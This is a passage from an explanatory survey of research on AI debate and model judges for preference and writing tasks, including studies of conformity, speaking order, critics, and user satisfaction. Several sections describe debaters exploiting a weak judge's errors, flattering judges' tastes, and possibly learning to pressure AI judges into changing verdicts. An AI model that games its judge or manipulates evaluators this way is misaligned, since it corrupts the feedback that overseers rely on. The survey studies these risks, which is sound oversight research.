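In the second study, the judges were biased before the debate began. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of their 507 participants started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific pair of statements, for example about US policy on supersonic aviation.

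Among people who judged debates alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The consultancy group started higher and had less room to improve, but it also finished lower. Another group answered a final question about a related point that the debaters hadn't discussed. After the debate, 58.4% answered it correctly, which wasn't significantly better than chance, so it is unclear how far the corrections spread.

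The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief before judging. Debate then raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. In both cases it moved slightly further towards its assigned belief, much as Irving and Askell feared when they described debate as an amplifier that could make weak judges worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. A model that sticks to an assigned belief may only be following instructions, so these figures are weaker evidence about beliefs that a model picked up in training.

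When judges discuss their verdicts, conformity could also make the majority's taste look stronger than it is. After the debates, some AI judges discussed their verdicts in groups of three copies of the same model. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right also changed their answer more often than those who were wrong, though the opposite happened in panels of different models. A panel split 60:40 over two letters could therefore end up more lopsided if it discussed them before voting. Separate votes would avoid this, and they also worked best for human judges, whose groups reached 65.3% accuracy when the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence.

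### How the format changes moral verdicts

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used questions closer to the landlord letter. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the ones that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the quarrels in pairs and assigned blame, stopping when they agreed or after four rounds. The two models answered at the same time in one format and took turns in the other.

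When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3.1% of quarrels and Claude on 28.2%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed only 0.6% of its verdicts, while Gemini changed 41.2%. But when the models took turns and GPT-4.1 spoke after Claude, it usually went along with Claude's verdict. The two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of quarrels in that order, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

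Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated the size of this effect statistically. If another model had just given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same one were 9.2 times higher, enough to raise a 30% chance to about 80%. The odds rose by a factor of 5.2 for Gemini and hardly at all for Claude.

GPT-4.1 also put more weight on personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two models put more on empathetic dialogue. Autonomy and honesty might favour the firm letter, and empathy the friendly one. If so, the speaking order could help decide which letter is chosen. Giovannelli and Kent also found that varying the values in CHAL affected the verdicts.

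These models were trying to agree on a verdict, with no separate judge and no reward for winning, so the figures don't predict how trained debaters would behave. They do show that a changed verdict is weak evidence of correction. The disputes were the same in both formats, but one model went from keeping its own verdict to adopting the other model's because it saw the other's answer at a different point.

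### The reply that argument corrects preferences

Defenders of debate can reply, in line with the second view, that argument removes preferences based on a mistake. If some judges prefer the firm draft because they think landlords can legally ignore a polite request, a debater who shows them the law could reduce the 60% lean before the reward model is trained on it.

The 2026 study of prior beliefs is good evidence that debate can correct a judge's mistaken belief. People who started with false beliefs about unfamiliar subjects often gave them up after a debate, as people did in the earlier study of claims about COVID-19. But the participants were choosing between true and false statements, so the results don't show whether a preference changes along with the belief behind it. The preference probably would change if the judge had no other reason for it, but a judge who simply likes firm letters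 might find another reason to prefer them.

There is also evidence that debate can protect a judge from error during training. In an experiment on maths problems, Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge made it easier for the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, but that an extra round of debate could compensate. This evidence doesn't extend to matters of taste. The judge in the experiment liked long critiques, which could be identified as an error because length has no bearing on whether a maths answer is right and the answers could be checked against a key. If a judge likes long letters, there is no answer key to check her preference against, and an extra round gives the debaters another chance to please her.

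The reply is therefore well supported for beliefs about the law, and plausible for beliefs about the tenant when the debaters can quote something. For tastes that don't rest on a belief, the closest evidence is Haiku's consistency on moral questions, which counts against the reply but has more than one explanation.

### Telling correction from flattery

An experiment could separate the two by using judges whose beliefs and tastes the researchers already know. It would need real tenants, because their own choices between drafts would show which letter suited them.

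1. Tenants with a repair problem share their messages to the assistant and choose between a firm and a friendly draft. The researchers select cases so that half of the tenants want each.
2. Judges answer questions about repair law and choose between letters on unrelated subjects. They do this twice, some weeks apart and with reworded questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks of this kind to find out whether a preference is stable.
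3. The researchers recruit equal numbers of judges who reliably like firm letters and judges who reliably like friendly ones. Within each group, half have a false belief about the law that makes the firm draft look necessary.
4. Each judge reads the tenants' drafts, first alone and then with a debate. Some debaters receive a description of the judge's taste and others don't. Some may quote the tenant's messages and others may quote only the law.

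Here are four patterns that the verdicts could show, with invented figures for how often judges pick the firm draft.

| | Judges who like firm letters | Judges who like friendly letters | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| Debate corrects the false belief | 65% | 35% | 50% | 30 points |
| Judges also set their taste aside | 52% | 48% | 50% | 4 points |
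| Debaters flatter each judge | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |

The average could mislead a developer here, because it is the same before debate as when the debaters flatter everyone, and it reaches 50% whether or not the judges set their taste aside. Both groups judge letters for the same tenants, so the gap between the groups measures taste.

To confirm that the debate corrected a false belief, the researchers would check which judges changed their minds. Judges who held the false belief should change their judgments after hearing the law, and judges who already knew the law should barely change theirs. If both groups changed equally, something other than the correction was persuading them. The change should also last when the judges see the drafts again a week later. If the debaters were flattering the judges, the gap would be larger when the debaters had a description of the judge.

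The last stage would be training, which can widen even a small gap. The researchers would train two copies of one assistant on debates, the first with judges who like firm letters and the second with judges who like friendly ones. With a gap of only 4 points and β = 0.1, the first copy would write the firm draft 69% of the time and the second 31%. Both copies would then write letters for new tenants whose preferences the researchers knew. If the copies wrote different letters for the same tenant, they would have learned their judges' tastes. If they wrote the same letter, and it was usually the one the tenant wanted, the debates would have taught them to use what tenants had said.

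## Whether debate improves verdicts on drafts and plans

Even judges with balanced tastes may gain nothing from a debate if they would reach the same verdicts by reading the drafts alone. To find out whether debate improves verdicts, researchers need a way to tell which verdicts are better, which is hard without an answer key. When Carro and colleagues tested debate on moral and contested questions, they acknowledged that their design couldn't measure the judge's accuracy.

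The clearest evidence that debate improves verdicts therefore comes from other kinds of tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is motivated by the problem of training models on tasks such as creative writing and experimental design, but its experiments use programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about patterns in grids, because a computer can check every answer.

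### Code and logic puzzles

A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy comparison has no critic. Neither setup requires a model to defend an answer it judges wrong, which makes consultancy harder to beat than in studies that make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time.

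The study scores judges with macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who says yes to everything. The F1 score for one kind of solution, correct or wrong, is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the F1 for wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one she rejects, and a miss is a wrong one she approves. Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the F1 for correct solutions.

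| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct solutions | F1, wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Rejects 15 of the 30 wrong solutions and 5 of the correct ones | 80% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Debate raised macro-F1 for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which judges had done some checking of their own.

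| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
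| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the successful pairs, the critic spotted wrong solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone, and the judge's score rose to within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable.

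Most of the gain came from rejecting bad work. Debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Adding rebuttals after the first critique changed few verdicts and didn't improve the scores, although the study didn't test whether rebuttals would help during training. On the code problems, judges given a second consultant still did worse than judges given a debate, so the benefit came from the critic rather than from the extra text.

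### What would have to hold for a letter

Calculating macro-F1 for letters would require labeling each letter right or wrong. That is easy for the statute a letter cites, but not for the choice between a firm draft and a friendly one. A critic that helps mainly by exposing wrong answers is less useful when neither draft is wrong.

The critic would also have to be better than the judge at predicting whatever the label measures. A developer could check this in advance by asking the critic and an unaided judge to predict, for example, which letters got a reply from the landlord within a week. If the critic did no better, there would be little reason to expect its arguments to help.

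Finally, the judge would have to check what the critic said. It could check a quotation against the lease, but it could hardly check a complaint that a sentence sounds cold. In their maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language. A judge of letters can't follow that instruction, because a letter to a landlord is supposed to be persuasive.

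*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that its result might carry over to cases where the judge may not notice a problem but can confirm it once a critic points it out. Its examples are a research proposal with a hidden causal assumption, an experiment with a confound, and a piece of writing whose sections contradict each other. A travel plan with a four-minute connection between two distant stations would be a similar case. The study presents this wider application as a hypothesis and leaves the testing to later work.

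### Greetings and the missing comparison

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), mainly at the Chinese search company Baidu, used a form of debate to judge writing that has no correct answer. They wanted a small model to write better greetings for occasions such as New Year or a friend's new car. A retrieval agent first supplies examples of good greetings. One agent then lists a greeting's strengths, another lists its weaknesses, and a judge weighs the two. A reviewer can overrule the judge.

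This system correctly predicted whether a greeting was popular online for 87.6% of 2,000 greetings. Users had often clicked on and copied half of the greetings, and the other half had attracted little interest. The retrieval agent's examples also came from greetings with many clicks and copies, which may have shown the judge what was popular before the debate began.

Wei and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time.

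| Version | Accuracy | Popular greetings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| No agent arguing for the greeting | 53.7% | 7.4% |
| No agent arguing against it | 50.1% | 100% |
| No judge | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| No reviewer | 76.4% | 77.5% |

Accuracy collapses when either debater is removed because the judge believes whoever is speaking. When it hears only complaints, it fails nearly every greeting, and when it hears only praise, it passes every one. The paper treats this collapse as proof that debate is the cornerstone of the system, but it doesn't include the test that would show whether debate helped, in which the judge reads the greeting with no debaters. The nearest substitute is a separate judge that used written principles and no debaters, and scored 85.5%. That judge differs from the debate system in so many ways that the 2-point gap between them can't be credited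 to the debaters' arguments.

The researchers used both systems to train the small model, then asked trained evaluators what share of its greetings were good. In some versions, the model first learned by imitating example greetings.

| Training | Common greetings | Ordinary greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on the debate system's verdicts | 94.6% | 91.2% |
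| Imitation, then the principle-guided judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Principle-guided judge without imitation | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The paper concludes that the principle-guided judge is the better teacher because it compares each system's best version. When both start from imitation, the debate system does better. The debate-based reward model has no result without imitation because that training run did not converge. The differences are also small. The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per test, so the 0.4-point lead on common greetings would amount to two greetings. The experiment shows that either reward can improve on imitation, but it doesn't show that the debate caused the improvement.

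### Debaters compared with a single reader

Other researchers have made the missing comparison, though with formats different from the debate game. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of model judges, reports that ChatEval, an early system in which several models discuss an answer before scoring it, improved the correlation with human ratings of open-ended answers by roughly 10% to 16% over a single model.

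Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond Consensus*. They had models score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with human ratings. In one condition, a single model scored each text. In another, a strict judge and a lenient judge read each other's scores and reasons over several rounds, and the researchers averaged their final scores. The error in the table is the root mean square error, a typical distance from the human score that weights large misses more heavily. The rank correlation measures how closely the models' ranking of the texts matches the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

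| Format | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, essays | Rank correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 0.935 | 0.813 | 0.424 | 0.409 |
| Two neutral judges | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.451 | 0.447 |

The strict judge lowered the scores. People gave the essays 3.49 on average and the single judge gave them 3.35, but the two judges assigned to be strict and lenient settled on 2.90. Two neutral judges who exchanged views in the same way came much closer to the single judge's score, so the assigned roles, rather than the discussion, caused most of the drop.

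The rank correlation also fell, which means that the pair put texts in a worse order. That matters in a choice between two letters, whereas a drop that affected every text equally would not. This is a warning for debate, which also tells its participants which side to take. The warning is limited because these were small models, neither gained anything by winning, and no separate judge decided between them. A judge who knows that a critic's job is to find fault might discount some of the criticism.

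A third result falls between these two. *CLIN* (2026) had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude rate the creativity of short Persian literary texts. Debate matched human ratings about as well as a simple majority vote, which did about as well as the best single model. If that holds for letters, a developer would do better collecting a few independent verdicts than running a debate.

### What model judges reward in fiction

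*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of how well a judge can do by reading alone. It uses 2,480 pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt. The winner of each pair is the story with clearly more upvotes, and it must have been posted later, so that it didn't win by being online longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, picked the winner 73% of the time. Small reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs did so 78% of the time.

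When they trained a model to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%. Explaining a verdict on a story seems to have introduced considerations that readers didn't care about, which is awkward for debate because a debate consists entirely of explanations. However, explanations that discussed the plot tended to accompany more accurate verdicts, so the content of the reasoning matters. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria suited to each prompt before choosing, and it reached 80.7% on the same benchmark. They describe that figure as agreement with commercial models, but they list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73%, the same as its score against Reddit's votes, so the 80.7% probably measures agreement with those votes too.

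Reddit upvotes measure how much readers enjoy a story, not how well a draft serves someone who has to use it, such as a tenant writing to a landlord. The pairs also exclude close calls, since the winner needed a clear lead in votes.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) examines model judges' preferences rather than their agreement with people. Training makes models write more predictable prose, and the researchers tested whether it also makes them favor such prose when judging. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. The models' own stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr, but their verdicts barely changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one, though the data can't rule out a shift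 of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

More seriously, trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order when asked which was "more creative". One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Every judge passed this test when asked which text was "better". Developers who write instructions for a debate's judge should therefore test the exact wording on cases with an obvious answer.

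The judges also often failed to notice when a story answered the wrong prompt. They preferred a story that fitted the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a serious fault in a judge of help, because a well-written draft is useless if it doesn't address the user's request. A critic could fix it with one sentence, such as "The user asked for a letter about heating, and this one is about damp." Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't include a critic, and larger models may not need one for such obvious mistakes.

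### Plans that people like and plans that work

The studies of greetings and stories measure how well a judge predicts what people like. With a plan, researchers can also test whether it works. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people multi-step maths and trivia questions, with two AI-written plans for each. Participants said which plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random. The researchers recorded whether each person answered correctly and how long it took, and adjusted for differences in skill.

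The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for only 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan for 59% and 56%, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. Differences between people don't explain this, because people who received the plan they had personally chosen did no better than people who received the one they had rejected.

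One maths question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games, along with her free throws and two-pointers per game, and asked for her average number of three-pointers. Most people preferred a plan that used totals for the whole season, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used a plan that worked game by game. For a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that asked for his "major films". The livelier phrase led several of them to an irrelevant page.

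A critic might have caught both problems by pointing out that the season totals involve bigger sums and more chances for error, and that "biggest box office hit" is a poor search term. But when Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, they found that most people had gone wrong while carrying out a correct step. A critic that only looks for false statements would approve such a plan. A useful critic would have to predict where people make mistakes, and it would probably learn that best from records of people using plans.

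The study had no debate or critique, and it used questions with known answers. No study published in 2026 appears to have tested debate or critique on plans, advice or long-form writing by measuring the actual user's results. The evidence that critics improve verdicts comes from code and logic, and the experiments that provide evidence about users did not include critics.

### Experts, later satisfaction and second thoughts

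Researchers who want to fill that gap have to choose how to measure improvement. They could test whether debate brings verdicts closer to those of experts, whether users are happier later with the drafts that win, or whether users stand by their choice after hearing the arguments. These measures can give different results. For example, a debate might persuade a tenant to send the firm letter, and a housing adviser might approve. The letter might get the heating back on by Friday but leave the tenant regretting for the next year that they upset the landlord.

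**Expert agreement** is the easiest to collect, since an expert can judge a letter without waiting for a reply. It can also correct for popularity. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice on personal problems above the top-voted Reddit advice for effectiveness and warmth. But Reddit users never voted on the AI advice, so they might have preferred it too.

Disagreement between people limits what agreement with human verdicts can show. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), people comparing pieces of creative writing agreed with each other 79% of the time. If each person departs from a shared verdict independently of the others, each gives that verdict about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79. A judge that was always right would then match one person's labels only about 88% of the time. Averaging several experts' verdicts raises this limit, but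 adding more housing advisers doesn't reveal how much this tenant minds a quarrel.

**Later satisfaction** is the user's own judgment, and it can expose advice that only sounds good. In *RLHS* (2025), people used an assistant to decide on a purchase, rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning more about what they had chosen. With an assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65. With one trained on ratings made in hindsight, the later score was 3.71. This is encouraging for debate, because an opposing debater could give the user some of what they would otherwise learn only after the purchase.

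Broad measures of satisfaction may not be sensitive enough to compare two drafts. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. If a conversation about someone's career makes no measurable difference to their well-being, the choice between two letters probably won't either. A narrower question, such as "Would you send the same letter again?", has a better chance of detecting a difference.

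The way people choose can also affect how they feel afterwards. In one of the studies in *Intuitive Choices Lead to Intensified Positive Emotions*, students who had gone against their intuition were less satisfied and had more regrets, though this may be because they faced harder decisions. But *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites research in which thinking about reasons influenced both what people chose and how satisfied they were. A tenant who preferred the friendly letter but chose the firm one after a debate might therefore be less happy with it, even if it works just as well.

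A verdict can be tested by whether the user keeps it after hearing both sides. This test fits the idea that the best draft is the one a person would choose on reflection, and it takes only minutes. But people also change their minds without hearing any arguments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and picked the same response only 68% of the time. We would expect that rate if each person had a usual favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The choices people had rated "slightly better" were the least consistent, and two competent drafts will often differ only slightly. If a third of users switched drafts after a debate, the debate might have had no effect, so researchers would need a second group who reread the drafts without a debate.

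People can also stand by a choice they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and explain why. In a fifth of cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many gave reasons that fitted the wrong response. So a user who defends a letter after a debate may be doing so only because they think they picked it. AI judges have a different weakness. Most of the models Wu tested detected the error when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, but the typical model gave in 91% of the time under explicit pressure to change its choice. A debater trained to win could learn to apply that pressure.

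A judge's confidence may help separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues on little-known science, people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Those were questions of fact, but the restaurant experiment by Russo and colleagues suggests that confidence is a poorer guide to preferences.

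Each standard suits a different part of the landlord letter. Housing advisers can judge whether the letter gets the law and the deadline right, and the tenant can say a month later whether the tradeoff was worth it. The tenant's own choice is the only standard for tone, and it counts for more if the tenant would still make the same choice later.

Plans are the easiest place to start, because researchers can measure whether they work without waiting a month. They could repeat the experiment by Balepur and colleagues with three groups. One group would choose between two plans after reading only the plans, another after also reading a single critique of each, and the third after reading a full debate. Everyone would have the same amount of time, so extra reading time couldn't explain any benefit. People who read only the plans should pick the more helpful one about 54% of the time. To have an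 80% chance of detecting a rise to 64%, the researchers would need about 380 pairs of plans in each group. If the critiques produced that rise and the full debate added nothing more, the result would match the one for code and logic, and developers could skip the rebuttals when they need only a verdict.
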